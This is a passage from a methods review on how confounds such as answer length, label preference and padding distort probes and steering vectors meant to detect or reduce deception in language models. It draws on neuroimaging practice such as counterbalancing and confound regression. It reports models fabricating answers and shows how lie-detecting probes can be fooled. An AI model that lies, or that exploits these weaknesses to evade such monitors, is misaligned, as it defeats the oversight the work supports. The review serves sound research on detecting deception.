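Luikham found such a case for deception itself in Llama 3.1 70B, using two vectors taken from the last token of the prompt. One came from prompts that instructed the model to fabricate, and the other from prompts that only gave it an incentive. The vectors were almost perpendicular at layer 35, with a cosine similarity of 0.052. Luikham subtracted each vector at layers 19 to 32 in scenarios where the model had fabricated an answer without being told to. Subtracting the vector from the instruction prompts turned 96.55 percent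 of the fabrications into honest answers, and subtracting the one from the incentive prompts turned 86.2 percent.

### Does successful steering validate a probe?

Researchers often treat steering as a causal check on a probe, but adding the probe's direction can change behavior as predicted even when the probe doesn't measure the intended variable. In Llama 3.2 1B, the predicted change came from the confound itself, the label preference. Steering can also miss a confound that ruins the probe, as with the ignored length coordinate, which has no effect on steering.

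*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) gives an even simpler counterexample. Gemma 2 2B puts JSON, a common data format, inside code fences (lines of backticks). The researchers took the model's output weights for an opening brace and subtracted those for a fence. The resulting direction separated fenced from clean output, and adding it removed the fences from every response, while none of 100 random directions did. A direction that captures only formatting can therefore pass the steering test. Passing shows that some part of the direction affects the behavior, which rules out a probe that reads only information the model ignores, but it doesn't show that this part represents the target concept.

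Failed steering is just as hard to interpret. Galeone and colleagues also asked the model about invented places, such as the capital of Norlandia. A probe separated questions about invented and real things with an AUROC of 1.000, but adding the difference in means made the model fabricate more answers instead of refusing. They conclude that detecting an invented name and acting on it are separate computations. But the probe may have read a surface feature of the names. The size of the name's vector at the input, before the model has computed anything, was enough to tell invented names from real ones with 83 percent accuracy. The researchers reply that they could also distinguish obscure real names from common ones, but those two groups probably differ in word frequency too.

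For deception, too, steering worked best where detection was poor. Luikham's most effective steering vectors came from the end of the prompt, where a probe for spontaneous deception had a balanced accuracy of only 0.53. Vectors from the response steered less well, although the probe reached 0.934 there. One possible reason is that the model prepares to follow its instructions at the end of the prompt. If so, subtracting the vector from the instructed prompts may work by cancelling an instruction to lie, and a probe for that instruction would have the problems described in the previous section.

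Whether steering appears to work also depends on what is measured. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* steered Llama 3.1 8B toward deception and measured both whether the model called a given transcript deceptive and how deceptive a judge found the model's own answers. On role-play scenarios, the difference-in-means direction moved the model's yes-or-no verdict by up to 35 percent of the gap between honest and deceptive transcripts. Steering in the opposite direction also moved the verdict toward "yes", by 12 percent, which suggests general disruption as well as a shift toward deception. The judge's ratings moved by at most 1.3 points on a ten-point scale for any direction tested, so a study that measured only the verdicts would have overstated the evidence for a causal direction for deception.

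### Unreliable vectors and attempts to split them

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. All seven produced steering vectors that worked on average but often had the opposite effect on individual examples. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that how well steering works depends mostly on the dataset, and that vectors transfer better when the model already behaves similarly under the old and new prompts. This is a drawback for honesty steering, which is meant to change what the model would otherwise do.

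Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for predictors of unreliable steering in 36 datasets about a model's behavior and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions and when the two classes were well separated along the vector. These measures help predict whether a vector will have a consistent effect, but they can't show that the effect is the intended one, because a confound can improve both. For example, if every honest answer begins with "Yes" and every deceptive one with "No", the differences will point in particularly similar directions.

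Another approach is to split the vector into parts and inspect them. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) matched each activation from one dataset with its nearest neighbor from another and subtracted the two. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each difference as a sum of a few components, here about 4 out of 16. To find out what a component does, they steered the model with it and asked another language model to describe the change.

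One of their vectors separated medical questions and answers from general ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, its components included clinical treatment, immunology and "frequent use of the word 'patients'". The last is a word-frequency feature, although a researcher might have called the whole vector "medicine". The researchers found that the changes from a single component were usually more alike across prompts than those from the whole vector. They also found that some components can work against a vector's intended effect, and that removing them can change behavior substantially.

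Hiramatsu and colleagues present these results as an existence proof, and neither of their datasets concerns honesty. Their procedure also filters out components that language-model judges consider irrelevant to the dataset, but a researcher looking for confounds would want to keep the shifts in style and tone. If honesty and a preferred answer always occur together in the training pairs, nothing in the data would lead the autoencoder to give them separate components.

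### What a study of honesty steering should measure

There is little direct evidence on how much surface features contribute to honesty steering, and the clearest demonstrations concern logic, agreement and code fences instead. Several studies report that steering makes models more honest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that the share of honest answers from Llama 3.3 70B on the MASK benchmark rose from 53.6 percent to between 75.5 and 81.2 percent, depending on the method. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) used the same benchmark on seven models because it separates honesty from knowledge. In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), honesty rose with steering strength and reached 60 percent at a coefficient of 1.

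These gains may well be real gains in honesty, but a higher score does not show what the vector changed. A score that rises steadily with steering strength does not show this either, since a vector for brevity or for the word "yes" could produce the same pattern. Kurzeja and a coauthor trained vectors that raised the TruthfulQA scores of two Gemini 1.5 models by more than 10 percent, then cautioned that the benchmark might not be measuring truthfulness. The correct answer on TruthfulQA is often a denial, so a vector could raise the score just by favoring denials.

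Four measurements would make such results much easier to interpret:

| Measurement | What to report | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Words per answer, with and without steering | Answers that seem more honest because they say less |
| Format | Share of answers in the expected layout, and share that the scoring program can read | Gains that come from readable answers |
| Label rates | How often the model gives each answer, separately for questions where it is true and where it is false | A preference for "yes" or "no" |
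| Random directions | The same scores for several random vectors of equal size, at the same layers and strength | Changes that any disturbance would cause |

A change in output format alone can greatly raise a model's score. A distilled DeepSeek model scored zero on CLUTRR because its output contained no answer that the scoring program could read, and steering raised the score to 100 percent. Yuan and Vlachos explain this as a forced label that happened to be correct. But Llama scored only 50 percent on this test by always giving the same label, so the DeepSeek model must have used both labels correctly. The steering vector may only have made the model give answers it could already work out in a form the program could read.

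Random directions are a necessary control because they can also change a model's answers. In Luikham's experiment, random vectors turned an average of 35 percent of the fabrications into honest answers. The deception vectors did far better, but without this comparison they would have seemed responsible for all of the change. The control vectors have to be random in activation space, because shuffling the labels of the examples may not remove the original effect. Yuan and Vlachos also built a control vector by shuffling labels, and it reversed the model's answers just as the original had. They attribute this to the preferred label, which apparently survived the shuffling.

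Researchers should also measure label rates on questions unrelated to honesty. *AntiPaSTO* (2026), a method for honesty steering, includes choices such as preferring blue or red and counts any shift in them as a false positive. If a vector makes a model confess more often and also say "yes" to blue, it has probably made the model more likely to say "yes" in general.

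## Counterbalancing the data

Counterbalancing means building or selecting data so that a confound has the same distribution among lies and honest answers. A probe then can't predict the label from that confound. Snoek and colleagues state this condition as statistical independence between the confound and the target. In the constructed example, balancing length in the training data changes the difference in means from (3.2, 2) to (0, 2), so the probe no longer depends on length.

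Researchers often check only that a feature is uncorrelated with the label, which is a weaker condition than independence. Suppose every lie has 50 words, while half of the honest answers have 20 words and the other half have 80. Length and lying are uncorrelated, but length still identifies every lie. A linear probe could exploit this if some coordinate of the activations were large for medium-length text. Two features can also reveal the label together even if each is independent of it. This happens if half of the lies are long with bullet points and half are short without them, while half of the honest answers are long without bullet points and half are short with them.

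Researchers can balance data by designing it that way from the start, discarding examples from existing data, or editing the text. Designing a balanced dataset requires control over the confound before data collection, which researchers don't always have. *Family lexicon*, a study of how the brain encodes familiar people and places, balanced the length of famous names when selecting them. It could not do this for the names of participants' own friends and relatives, so it corrected for length afterwards. Similarly, a researcher can choose the length of a prompt but learns the length of a model's answer only after the model has written it.

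### What discarding does to the score

Snoek and colleagues tested discarding on brain scans of 122 women and 95 men, using a classifier that predicted gender from brain structure. Brain size alone predicted gender with an F1 score (a measure of classification performance) of about 0.8, where chance was 0.5. They removed participants until brain size no longer correlated with gender at a significance threshold of 0.1, which left 117 of the 217 participants for the gray matter analysis and 131 for white matter. In many of the analyses, especially of gray matter, the classifier did better than before, even though having less data and no help from brain size should have made it worse.

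Balancing can raise a probe's accuracy if the typical examples are harder to classify than the exceptions. Suppose 80 percent of lies are long and 80 percent of honest answers are short, so a researcher discards some long lies and short honest answers to balance length. If a probe classifies 69 percent of these typical examples correctly and 93 percent of the exceptions, its accuracy is 0.8 × 69 + 0.2 × 93, or 74 percent, before balancing. When typical examples and exceptions are equally common, its accuracy is 81 percent. Typical examples are harder when the confound and the target have opposite effects on the model's activations. For instance, if lying raises a coordinate and length lowers it, the two effects partly cancel in a long lie.

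Snoek and colleagues illustrated the effect by simulating 1,000 datasets and picking the one in which discarding examples helped most, raising accuracy from 0.589 to 0.801. The classifier got 75 percent of the discarded examples wrong but only 20 percent of the retained ones. This is an extreme case, but the classifier also did better on retained than on discarded participants in the real scans. In another simulation, discarding examples raised the score only when the confound accounted for little of the data's information about the target.

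They call the higher score a bias because the remaining participants no longer represent the population. This objection is weaker for a lie detector if lies in the dataset are long only because of the prompts' wording. If length and lying are unrelated in deployment, 81 percent is the better estimate in the example above. But discarding examples can also change the sample in ways unrelated to the confound, so it is worth scoring the probe on the discarded examples too.

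The 2018 preprint criticizes all counterbalancing, including designs that researchers balance before collecting data. The abstract of the 2019 version by Snoek and colleagues criticizes only post hoc counterbalancing, and adds that some of the discarded examples "would be wrongly classified". It also makes a weaker claim for the alternative, a form of confound regression, which it says "appears to" control for confounds appropriately. The narrower criticism fits the evidence better, since all of their tests of counterbalancing discarded examples from existing data. A researcher who writes a long and a short version of every answer can balance length without discarding any.

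Discarding examples also narrows the range of the data. *Confounds in neuroimaging* gives the example of matching men and women on strength, which would remove much of the data from the strongest and weakest people. If lies have 100 to 300 words and honest answers 5 to 120, matching on length leaves only answers of 100 to 120 words, so the probe is not trained on very short answers such as one-word denials. Some studies repeat the selection to avoid depending on a single subset. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* did so 100 times, each time drawing a random subset of trials that balanced the participants' responses and the task rule. Repetition averages out random differences between subsets, but it does not remove a bias that they all share.

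### A balanced experiment with zero percent accuracy

A dataset that is balanced as a whole can become unbalanced when a researcher splits it for testing. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2018) demonstrate this in *The Same Analysis Approach* with a four-run experiment. Each run contains one trial of condition A and one of condition B. A comes first in runs 1 and 2, and B comes first in runs 3 and 4. The measurement is 10 in the first trial of each run and 20 in the second, whatever the condition.

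| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Condition B | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

The averages are equal, so a t-test correctly finds no difference between the conditions. But a classifier trained on three runs and tested on the fourth has an accuracy of 0 percent. Without run 1, the average is 16.7 for A and 13.3 for B, so the classifier learns that A has the higher values. In run 1, A is 10 and B is 20, so the classifier gets both wrong. The same happens whichever run the researcher leaves out.

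This happens because removing a run with one order leaves a majority of runs with the other order. Condition and order are then correlated in the training data, and correlated in the opposite direction in the test data. More runs would not help in this noise-free example. Leaving out two runs at a time, one with each order, keeps the training data balanced and gives an accuracy of exactly 50 percent. Choosing the order at random for each run gives 50 percent only on average. Of all possible experiments with four runs, three eighths give an accuracy of 0 percent, half give 75 percent and one eighth give 100 percent.

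Görgen and colleagues found the same effect in real scans of 17 people. A classifier could distinguish first trials from second trials, so order affected the data. When they balanced order only across the whole experiment, cross-validation that left out one run at a time gave accuracies significantly below chance. When they also balanced order within each training set, the effect disappeared.

Could this happen with pairs of prompts? The arithmetic suggests so, though this is an inference and not a reported result for language models. Suppose a researcher writes n pairs of honest and deceptive answers. The lie is the longer answer in half of them and the shorter one in the rest, and the researcher leaves out one pair at a time for testing. If the lie in the left-out pair is the longer answer, lies in the training data are slightly shorter on average. In the notation used earlier, with a for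 the effect of deception and b for the effect of length, the training data have a difference in means of 2a − 2b/(n − 1). The left-out lie differs from its honest partner by 2a + 2b. If a and b are perpendicular and we ignore noise, the lie's score exceeds its partner's by

4|a|² − 4|b|²/(n − 1)

If the layer doesn't encode deception, a is zero and the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round. If it does, whether length can reverse the ranking depends on the number of pairs. With 100 pairs, the effect of length would have to be about ten times that of deception. But researchers also hold out whole wordings of an instruction, and they usually have only a few. With four wordings, two of which produce longer lies and two shorter ones, a length effect 1.7 times that of deception is enough to reverse the ranking. Balancing length within each wording would prevent this.

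Splitting a pair between the training and test data creates a different problem. If the honest answer about Paris is in the training data and the lie about Paris is in the test data, the probe has been trained on Paris only with the honest label, so it will score the lie as slightly more honest than it should. Görgen and colleagues similarly warn about assigning patients and their matched controls to different partitions. Both members of a pair should therefore stay in the same fold (one of the parts into which the researcher divides the data for testing).

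### Running the same analysis on the confound

Researchers often look for confounds with a simpler method than they use for the main result. In the four-run experiment, reaction times might be 100 milliseconds in first trials and 200 in second trials. A t-test on the reaction times would find no difference between A and B, which would wrongly reassure the researcher. Görgen and colleagues instead recommend the "same analysis approach", which applies the complete analysis, with the same classifier and the same splits, to three other kinds of input:

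- variables from the experimental design, such as the condition or the trial number
- other measurements, such as reaction times
- simulated data with no effect in them

In the four-run experiment, the condition gives 100 percent, so the analysis can detect a real effect. The run number gives 50 percent, as it should, and random numbers give 50 percent on average. But the trial number and the reaction times both give 0 percent, which reveals the problem. The test on trial number needs no brain data, so the researcher could have run it before scanning anybody.

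For a probe, this means keeping the same folds, classifier and metric but replacing the activations with the word count. A score well above or below chance is a warning. The text-only baselines described earlier are similar, but if they use a different classifier or different folds, they could miss a problem caused by how the data are split.

The simulated data can also reveal confounds that don't change the average. In another example from Görgen and colleagues, participants pressed a button with the left hand 12 times per run and with the right hand 3 times. The researchers averaged the scans for each hand and then classified the averages. They found significant differences across much of the brain within two seconds of the press, which is too early for the blood-flow response. When they ran the same analysis on random numbers, 33 percent of the results were significant, rather than the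 5 percent expected by chance.

This happened because an average of 3 scans is noisier than an average of 12. In the training data, the average of the noisier class tends to land further from its true mean, which pulls the classifier's boundary toward that side. Most examples of the less noisy class then fall on the correct side, while the noisier class splits more evenly, so total accuracy is above chance. With equal numbers of presses, the false positive rate fell to 5.4 percent.

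A probe that averages activations over an answer's tokens could have the same problem when lies are shorter than honest answers. Its accuracy might exceed chance even if the two classes had identical means. The AUROC would remain near 0.5 if the noise is symmetric, because a noisier score is equally likely to be too high or too low. This is one reason to report both accuracy and AUROC.

### Balancing and regression in a study of drinking

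*Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* (Rane, de Man and colleagues, 2022) compared several confound corrections on the same data. The study used brain scans taken at ages 14, 19 and 22 to predict which participants would misuse alcohol by age 22. Sex and recruitment site were confounds, since risky drinking was more common among men at most sites, and more common in Dublin, London and Nottingham than at the sites in mainland Europe. A method called the "same analysis approach" confirmed that sex and site could each predict drinking, and that the scans could predict both sex and site.

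When the researchers discarded participants until the groups matched, the confounds were no longer linked to drinking. But this left them with about 100 to 250 fewer training examples, and the scans no longer predicted drinking significantly. Confound regression, the subject of the next section, left traces of the confounds that non-linear classifiers could sometimes still detect. The researchers instead chose oversampling, which duplicates randomly chosen members of the smaller groups. This also balanced the confounds, and the scans still predicted drinking significantly.

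Choosing a correction because it preserves a significant result makes false positives more likely. Rane and colleagues guarded against this by comparing the corrections on 80 percent of the data and reporting final results on the rest, where the classifiers reached accuracies of 73 to 78 percent. They also duplicated participants only in the training data, so that copies of the same person could not appear in both the training and test data.

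Duplicating examples doesn't add information, though. If a dataset contains only five short lies, a probe with thousands of parameters can memorize them, however many times they are copied.

Accuracy also fell to near chance when the researchers trained on some sites and tested on another, even though balancing had removed the link between site and drinking from the training data. A deception probe trained on several balanced datasets could likewise fail on a new one.

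### Minimal pairs and crossed designs

Researchers who study language models can often write the examples they are missing. A minimal pair consists of two examples that differ only in the feature under study. For honesty, the wording of the answer can even stay the same while the facts change. Suppose a model reads a log about a backup and then reports what happened:

| | "The backup succeeded" | "The backup failed" |
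|---|---|---|
| Log: the backup succeeded | Honest | False |
| Log: the backup failed | False | Honest |

In this crossed design, every log occurs with every answer. Each answer is honest once and false once, so its length, tone and wording can't predict the label, and neither can the log on its own. A confound remains because the honest answer always repeats a word from the log, and a probe could detect the repetition. To prevent this, the researcher could reword half of the logs, using phrases such as "all files copied" or "disk full, process stopped".

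If answers can be in prose or bullet points, a crossed design also needs honest and deceptive answers in both formats. Devbunova used paired training data to do this for evaluation awareness.

A fully crossed design with k two-valued confounds and a binary label has 2^(k+1) combinations. Five confounds give 64 combinations, or 3,200 examples at 50 each. A smaller design can balance each confound separately, but it may leave combinations of confounds that predict the label, as with the long answers and bullet points above. The full design also lets the researcher report a score for each combination, which shows where the probe fails.

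### Padding only one class

Editing existing text takes less work than writing new examples, but the edit can introduce a new confound. For example, *Rift* added "Note:" tokens to lengthen its honest prompts so that length no longer predicted the label. Because only honest prompts contained this filler, its presence predicted the label instead.

Padding the honest prompts raised the paper's measure of activation spread from 0.160 to 0.179, compared with 0.238 for lies. Repeating one token probably adds less variety to the activations than ordinary text of the same length would, so the padding may correct for only part of the effect of length.

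The filler is a more obvious problem for the paper's linear probes. In one test, a probe trained on English prompts had to detect lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Padding raised the average length of the honest prompts from 42.8 to 72.9 tokens, matching the prompts for lying, and the AUROC was 1.000 in every language. *Rift* concludes that the signal is about deception and not prompt length, but a probe that had only learned to recognize the filler could get the same score. The filler did not create the separation, since the probes also scored 1.000 without it, but adding it replaced one cue that could explain the score, prompt length, with another, the filler itself.

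A test across model families suggests that the filler was not neutral. A probe trained on Qwen 2.5 and tested on Phi-3 had an AUROC of 0.96 before padding and close to 0 afterwards, which means it still separated the classes but ranked them in reverse. Padding had also made the honest and deceptive prompts much less similar in Phi-3 than in the other models. Probes still transferred between Qwen 2.5 and SmolLM2, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90. The author acknowledges that the Phi-3 result could reflect either a length confound or an artifact of the padding.

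When one class is longer to begin with, padding can't equalize both the length and the amount of filler. A compromise is to add a random amount of filler to both classes. If every prompt received between 0 and 300 filler tokens, an original gap of about 30 tokens would let length alone predict the label with an AUROC of only about 0.60, and the amount of filler wouldn't predict it at all. A better solution for *Rift* would be to write honest prompts that are as long as the others and also ask for role-play, but in which the character tells the truth.

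### Confounds that nobody listed

Counterbalancing only works for confounds that researchers have thought of, but random assignment can help with some of the others. If researchers randomly choose which questions come with an instruction to lie, topic, difficulty and any other property of the questions will be roughly balanced in a large dataset. But random assignment can't balance features of the instruction itself, such as a playful tone or a role for the model to play. It also doesn't help with spontaneous lies, because researchers can't assign which questions the model will lie about.

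Compliance is particularly hard to balance because the data must include honest answers that disobey instructions and lies that nobody asked for. Von Klinski and colleagues had to insert the disobedient honest replies into their repaired training set, so their probe learned partly from text the model would almost never write. The probe did well on their tests, but most of those tests also used inserted answers. A probe trained on such data also needs testing on answers the model wrote itself, even if these are less balanced.

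## Confound regression

A researcher who can't rewrite the data can keep every example and correct the activations instead. Confound regression estimates how much each coordinate of the activation changes with the confound, then subtracts that change. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Confound-leakage* as the default way to handle confounds in observational data.

### The procedure

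Suppose the confound c is the number of words in an answer. The steps are:

1. Divide the examples into folds and set one fold aside for testing.
2. On the training folds, fit a linear regression for each coordinate j of the activation: x_j = α_j + β_j·c + residual.
3. Subtract the prediction, leaving x_j − (α̂_j + β̂_j·c), where the hats mark estimates. Use the estimates from the training folds for the test fold too.
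4. Train the probe on the corrected training activations and score it on the corrected test activations.
5. Repeat with each of the other folds as the test fold.

If a coordinate rises by 0.02 per word, for example, a 100-word answer loses 1.6 more than a 20-word answer. With several confounds, the least-squares solution for all coordinates at once is

β̂ = (CᵀC)⁻¹CᵀX, and the corrected activations are X − Cβ̂

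Here X has one row per example and one column per coordinate, and C has a column of ones plus one column per confound. Correcting a new answer requires its length but not its label, so the procedure also works in deployment.

Adding length as an extra input to the probe works when the researcher wants to interpret a coefficient, because an ordinary regression estimates the effect of each variable with the others held fixed. But decoding studies report how well the whole classifier predicts. Snoek and colleagues point out that another useful predictor can only raise this measured performance, so adding it can't show how much of the performance came from the confound.

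### Fitting the confound alone or together with the target

In the notation used earlier, an activation is y·a + c·b + noise, where a is the effect of deception and b the effect of length. Let y and c both take the values +1 and −1 equally often, and let r be their correlation. Regressing the activations on c alone gives the slope b + r·a. The extra r·a appears because long answers are more often lies, so part of the effect of deception ends up in the estimated effect of length. After the subtraction, the difference in means is

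2a + 2r·b − 2r(b + r·a) = 2(1 − r²)a

The effect of length has disappeared, and the remaining vector points along a but is shorter. In the constructed example r is 0.8, so 36 percent of the original 2a remains, and if r were 1, nothing would remain.

The alternative is to fit the confound c and the target y together, x_j = α_j + β_j·c + γ_j·y + residual, and subtract only β̂_j·c. With unlimited data, this estimates β_j correctly and leaves the whole effect of deception in place. The researcher needs the labels to fit the regression but not to correct new answers.

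On the constructed example, the joint fit gives an AUROC of 0.92, the same as the coordinate that encodes only deception. Regression on length alone gives 0.67, because most lies are long and removing length also removes some of their deception signal. On data where most lies are short, the same correction raises the AUROC to 0.98. A large drop after confound regression therefore doesn't prove that the original probe relied on length. The researcher can also apply the corrected probe's weights to the uncorrected activations. This gives 0.92 in the example, but only because a and b are perpendicular.

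With limited data, the joint fit can add length information to activations that never encoded it. Suppose a layer has 4,096 coordinates of independent noise, and the researcher has 500 training answers with the same correlation of 0.8 between length and deception. Chance produces small false effects of both variables in every coordinate. Because the variables are correlated, the fit tends to underestimate the effect of deception where it overestimates the effect of length. In such a coordinate, subtracting the false length effect lowers the values for long answers, and the probe learns to treat low values as a sign of lying. Each error is tiny, but together they make the probe detect length. By this calculation, a difference-in-means probe would score about 0.90 on new answers, as much as length alone, and would still score about 0.62 with 100,000 training answers. Regressing the activations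 on length alone would correctly give 0.5.

The coordinates of real activations are correlated, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The joint fit is safer when there are far more examples than coordinates, and running it on random numbers first would show how much length it adds. The two methods are not interchangeable, although a footnote in the preprint by Snoek and colleagues describes a version of the joint fit as equivalent to confound regression.

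### Reaction times and the decoding of rules

According to Snoek and colleagues, *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis* (Todd, Nystrom and Cohen, 2013) was the first paper to use confound regression in fMRI decoding. Several studies had reported that activity in the prefrontal cortex reveals which rule a person is using to match responses to stimuli. Todd and colleagues suspected that some of the classifiers in these studies were detecting how long people took to respond.

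Experimenters usually make sure that two rules are equally hard on average, but one participant may be slower with rule A and another with rule B. Suppose a brain region simply becomes more active the longer someone works on a trial. The difference in activity between A and B might be +2 in the first participant and −2 in the second. A classical analysis averages these differences to zero, so the confound cancels. A decoding analysis trains a separate classifier for each participant, and each classifier can learn whichever direction holds for that person. Both might reach 80 percent accuracy, and averaging these accuracies doesn't cancel the confound because accuracy doesn't depend on the direction of the difference.

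Todd and colleagues found this pattern in a new dataset. Standard decoding appeared to reveal rules in the prefrontal cortex and the classical analysis did not, but the decoding result disappeared when they controlled for reaction time.

Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014), in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*, replied with their own data. They compared two ways of removing the effect of reaction time and found that it made a negligible difference to the decoding of rules. They agreed that decoding is more sensitive to confounds than classical methods, but argued that this calls for more careful experiments, not a return to a less sensitive analysis.

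The disagreement may come partly from the correction method. Todd and colleagues fitted their regression to the whole dataset before dividing it into folds, which can bias accuracy downward. Woolgar and colleagues included reaction time when they first estimated each activity pattern from the scanner's time series, and they still found widespread decoding. Snoek and colleagues suggest that the bias could explain Todd and colleagues' null result. This is plausible, but the two studies also used different data, and reaction time may have mattered more in one of them.

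The same problem can arise when researchers train a separate probe for each dataset or model and average the scores. If 90 percent of lies are long in one dataset and 90 percent are short in another, length is balanced overall. A classifier that uses only length would then score 0.50 if fitted to the combined data, but 0.90 on each dataset if fitted to them separately. These researchers therefore need to control length within each dataset.

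### Why the regression belongs inside the folds

Snoek and colleagues tested both versions of the regression on the brain scans described in the previous section, where brain size correlated with gender at about 0.6. When they fitted the regression to the whole dataset, performance fell significantly below chance in all of the white matter analyses and some of the gray matter ones. When they fitted it within each training fold, performance was lower than without correction but significantly above chance in every analysis.

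An extreme case shows where the below-chance scores come from. Suppose every lie is long and every honest answer is short. After regression on the whole dataset, no coordinate has any linear relation to length, so lies and honest answers have the same average on every coordinate. If the data is then split into ten equal folds, and the lies in the nine training folds happen to average 0.1 above the common mean on one coordinate, the lies in the test fold must average 0.9 below it. The probe learns that high values indicate lies, so it ranks the test fold in reverse. The same problem occurred in the four-run experiment, where balancing the whole dataset unbalanced its parts.

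Snoek and colleagues simulated confound regression on noise that had no information about the target, so accuracy should have been 50 percent. When they ran the regression on the whole dataset, accuracy fell as they added features and as the correlation between confound and target increased. It reached 0 percent with 1,000 features and a perfect correlation. When they ran the regression within each fold, accuracy stayed at chance. Whole-dataset regression worked well in another simulation with only five features, so a test with few features could easily miss the problem. Probes use activations with thousands of coordinates, and the bias is large at that size.

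More, Eickhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*, tested whole-dataset and fold-wise regression on new participants. They trained classifiers to predict sex from resting brain activity in 377 people, with brain size and age as confounds, and then applied them to 54 others. Whole-dataset regression brought the cross-validated accuracy close to chance, while fold-wise regression gave an estimate nearer to the performance on the new participants. This supports the fold-wise version fairly well, though 54 people is a small test sample.

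According to More and colleagues, *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI* recommends whole-dataset regression because its more aggressive removal may be desirable. For a deception probe, this caution could be misleading. A researcher who sees only the corrected score can't tell whether an AUROC below 0.5 comes from the whole-dataset regression or from the probe responding to something like obedience, which ranked true answers below false ones in the tests by von Klinski and colleagues.

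Fold-wise regression also assumes that the confound affects the test data in the same way as the training data. More and colleagues tested their classifiers on 484 people from a different project, which used another scanner and covered a much wider range of ages. No method of correcting the new data was consistently best. One method fitted a single regression to both datasets combined, which left brain size correlated with the corrected features in each dataset.

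Language models may have a similar problem. Merzouk and colleagues note that a probe for remaining length can succeed on synthetic prompts by using whatever feature determines length in those prompts, and that its direction may not carry information about length in other text. When they trained probes on natural text, the direction also worked on the synthetic prompts. Researchers who want to subtract the effect of length from new kinds of answers should therefore estimate that effect on varied text.

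### Regressing out the length of names

*Family lexicon* may be the closest published parallel in neuroscience to the text-length problem, because it had to correct for the length of personal names. Thirty-three people read the names of eight people and eight places from their own lives, along with 16 famous names, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. Each name appeared 24 times, and the researchers averaged the recordings. They then used language-model vectors, built from questionnaire answers and Wikipedia pages, to predict the brain's response to each name.

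A longer name takes longer to read, so it can change the brain recording even when the meaning is the same. For each train-test split of the names, the researchers used software from Snoek and colleagues to fit a regression from name length to the recordings in the training set, then subtracted its predictions from the recordings in both sets. After this correction, name length alone did not significantly predict the brain responses at any time point (lowest p = 0.145). The vectors from their larger language model still predicted the responses between 250 and 800 milliseconds after the name appeared.

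Probe studies could usefully copy the practice of testing the confound again after the correction. A non-significant result doesn't prove that the correction removed every trace of length, though, and the test may miss some kinds of relationship. The study also predicted brain activity from a model instead of predicting a label from brain activity, so it shows that the correction is practical but not how much it would change a decoding score.

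### Effects that a straight line misses

Linear regression removes only the linear part of a confound's effect. Suppose answers have 20, 50 or 80 words, and one activation coordinate is 1 for 50-word answers and 0 for the others. If 20-word and 80-word answers are equally common, the fitted line is flat, so the regression subtracts the same amount from this coordinate for every answer. If all the lies have 50 words, a probe on the corrected activations can still identify them all by length.

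Snoek and colleagues mention this limit in a footnote, mainly as a concern for nonlinear classifiers. The example shows that a linear probe can have the same problem if the activations already contain the curve. The risk is realistic for language models because Moon and colleagues used a nonlinear network to read length from activations, and a linear regression might not capture everything their network did. One remedy is to add the square or logarithm of length to C. Another is to divide the answers into ranges of length and subtract each range's average activation, which removes differences between the ranges whatever the shape of the curve.

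Dinga and colleagues, whose work Hamdan and colleagues summarize, found that regression may leave confounding information behind, especially when the features are far from normally distributed. They adjust the predictions instead of the inputs. For a deception probe, the researcher would collect an uncorrected probe's scores on test data, predict the label from length alone, then predict it from both length and the probe's score. The improvement measures what the probe adds beyond length. Nonlinear relationships are much easier to model this way because each answer has one score instead of thousands of coordinates.

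This is a better way to evaluate a probe, but it doesn't improve the probe itself. The difference-in-means probe in the constructed example provides information beyond length, yet it still fails when most lies are short.

### When removal adds information

Regressing out a confound can also make it easier to decode, which Hamdan and colleagues call confound-leakage. To study it, they regressed out the target itself, the strongest possible confound, which should leave nothing to predict. In predicting which bank customers would subscribe to a deposit, a small decision tree (a classifier that applies a series of thresholds) had an AUROC of 0.75 before the removal and 0.98 after.

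The regression might have removed noise that was hiding a real pattern, or it might have leaked the target into the features. To find out which, the researchers shuffled each feature across customers, which destroyed any real pattern, and ran the procedure again. The tree scored 0.48 without regression and 0.99 with it, and only leakage can explain the 0.99.

For example, suppose a binary feature (0 or 1) is 1 in 52 percent of lies and 48 percent of honest answers. Regressing out the label subtracts 0.52 from every lie and 0.48 from every honest answer. Lies now have the values −0.52 and 0.48, and honest answers have −0.48 and 0.52. The two classes have the same mean, as intended, but a decision tree with three thresholds can now separate them perfectly, even though the original feature was almost useless for telling them apart.

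Leakage also occurred with skewed continuous features, and it grew with the number of features. Across ten benchmark datasets, removing the target from the features improved random forests (collections of decision trees) and small neural networks on seven datasets each, but it lowered the performance of logistic regression, as it should.

Real confounds predict the target less well than the target itself does, but regressing them out can still leak information about the target into the features. Hamdan and colleagues used 6,016 speech features to predict which of 126 people had attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). A random forest scored 0.71, and regressing out age, sex, education and a depression score raised this to 0.86. Depression was mostly responsible, since regressing it out alone gave 0.91, and still gave 0.84 after the features had been shuffled. A clinic that used the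 corrected model to diagnose ADHD might be detecting depression instead.

Better performance after regression is a warning sign of leakage, but doesn't prove it. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports slightly better predictions after removing sex, age and education, and infers that these variables leaked. Removing a confound that had been masking the target could produce the same small improvement, and the shuffling test is one way to try to distinguish the two explanations. Hamdan and colleagues caution that no known procedure can rule out leakage completely.

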